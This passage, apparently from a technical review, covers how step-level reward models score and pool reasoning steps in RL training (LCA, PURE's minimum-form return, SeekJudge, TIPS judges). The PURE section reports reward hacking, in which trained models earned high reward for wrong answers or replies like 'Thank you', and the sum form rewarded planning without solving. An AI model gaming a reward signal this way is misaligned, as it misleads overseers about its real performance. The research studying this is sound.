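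LCA's error signal is also spread fairly evenly across prefixes in these experiments. At a temperature of 1, one prefix can have at most 2.7 times the weight of another, because all the scores lie between 0 and 1. LCA's advantage may therefore come partly from the rest of its design. It predicts error probabilities with a separate classification layer, whereas the implicit model's scores come from changes to the probability of every token. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* cites evidence that implicit rewards generalise poorly. An experiment that changed only the pooling, from a weighted sum to a plain one, would show how much of LCA's advantage comes from the weighting.

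### Adding up step scores to train an agent

A reward model's step scores can also cause problems when another model trains on them. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with two definitions of return. The usual sum form adds up all the step rewards from the current step onwards. The minimum form, which they call PURE, sets the return to the lowest of these rewards for each step up to and including the worst one, and to 0 for later steps. The table shows both for a solution with a mistake in its third step.

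| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step reward | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sum form | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Minimum form | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

With the sum form, the first two steps score well even though they led to a mistake, and adding similar steps would raise the return further. Cheng and colleagues describe a training example in which a model wrote three sensible planning steps and then made calculation errors. The sum form made the planning more likely and the calculation less likely. Models trained this way learned to plan without solving the problem.

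To implement the minimum form, Cheng and colleagues multiply each step reward by a weight and leave the rest of the training program unchanged:

$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

These are the softmax weights that LCA uses, except that the minus sign gives the lowest scores the most weight. At temperature $T=0.1$, the weighted rewards add up to approximately the lowest score.

On a base model with 7 billion parameters, training with the sum form collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30, down from 39.5 before training. The minimum form stayed stable for over 200 steps and reached 49.3. Training on checked final answers alone reached 48.3 but needed about three times as many steps to get to the same accuracy. Combining the minimum form with answer checks on a tenth of the problems gave the best result, 53.3. Almost all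 of the gain from combining them came from one benchmark, AMC23. On the other four, the minimum form, answer checks alone and the combination averaged between 45.3 and 46.0.

The minimum form only temporarily prevented the models from exploiting the reward model. At step 270, the model trained on step rewards alone began to earn high rewards for wrong answers. Some models learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model found no error in these replies because it processes text from left to right and has no information about whether a solution will follow.

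Cheng and colleagues trained their reward model on the human step labels in PRM800K, so these experiments concern how step scores are used. The model's scores measure whether each step is correct, and it was not trained to make their sum meaningful. A solution with twenty correct steps is not worth twice as much as one with ten if both reach the same answer. The collapse is therefore not evidence against fitting step rewards to a total. Cheng and colleagues also list a score of 48.9 on the same benchmarks for a model that other researchers had trained with implicit step rewards and answer checks.

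*SeekJudge*, the reward framework for computer-use agents, averages the step scores so that length alone earns nothing. The reward for attempt $i$ is

$$R_i=S_i^{\text{traj}}+\frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i}S_{i,k}^{\text{step}}$$

where $S_i^{\text{traj}}$ is a score for the whole attempt and $N_i$ is its number of steps. An agent could still gain by adding good steps after a bad one, since they would raise the average.

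In tests on presentation software, adding the averaged step scores raised the agent's success rate on new tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. When each step got its own score in addition to the shared reward, the success rate rose in two of six combinations of agent and software and fell in four, with changes between −10.0 and +10.3 points. The framework sorts steps into nine classes, and a human rubric sets the score for each class, so the step scores did not come from fitting a total, as was also the case in PURE.

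### Step judgements from written reasoning

Fan and colleagues avoid pooling altogether. Their method, TIPS, trains a language model to act as a judge that explains itself:

1. The judge reads a problem and a proposed solution and writes out its reasoning.
2. It then labels every step as valid or invalid, and the final answer as correct or incorrect.
3. The program gives it a reward of 1 if its label for the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward.
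4. The judge repeats this several times for the same solution. As in *SeekJudge*, every part of an attempt gets the same credit, based on how the attempt's reward compares with the group's average.

This spreads credit about as evenly as possible, but attempts that check the steps carefully tend to reach the right verdict, so training favours them.

With 3,200 labelled solutions, TIPS raised the ProcessBench score of one version of Qwen3-4B from 63.8 to 77.7, and that of a version trained to reason at length from 60.3 to 85.2. The latter scored well above the implicit model trained on 197,000 solutions (41.5). It also scored above GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4), a much more general model used without special training, but below OpenAI's older o1-mini (87.9).

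Fan and colleagues support the method with an inequality. Let $Z$ be the judge's written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome label, and $R$ what the model has computed before it starts to write. If the judge gets the outcome wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ge H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information the reasoning contains about the step labels. On the right, $H$ measures uncertainty, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$. If the two outcomes seem equally likely before the judge starts to reason, the first term is 1 bit. With an error rate of 10%, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the third term is 0, so the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about those labels.

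But this information doesn't have to show where the error is. Because the step labels determine the outcome, reasoning that shows only that the answer is wrong still contains information about those labels. The bound is at most 1 bit, whereas locating an error among eight equally likely steps takes 3 bits. The inequality therefore allows the same failure as maximum pooling, in which a judge recognises wrong answers without finding the mistake.

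One of the base models did fail in a similar way. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version first trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, improved on both measures. Fan and colleagues recommend stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the judge's answers get shorter, both of which can be measured without step labels.

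The method depends on the judge writing out its reasoning before it gives its labels. Training raised the judge's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points with this reasoning, but by only 0.7 points without it. Better problem solving does not explain the gain, because ordinary training on mathematics problems left the same model's score almost unchanged, at 62.8.

TIPS also starts with knowledge that the pooled models have to learn from labels. Its prompt defines an invalid step and asks for the first one, and the model already scores above 60 before training. The outcome labels strengthen an ability the model largely has already, so the result doesn't show that they could teach it from nothing. Training improved the reasoning version's choices among eight solutions only slightly, from 72.8% to 73.3%.

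The gains were smaller for agents that search the web or use other tools. Across three base models, the share of attempts in which the judge found the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, to at most 49.1%. Fan and colleagues point out that such an agent often fails because it left something out, in which case there may be no wrong step to find. The method is also slower to use than LCA, which scores all the steps in a single reading. In the test with and without reasoning, the judge wrote about 1,800 tokens per solution when it reasoned and 48 when it gave only labels.
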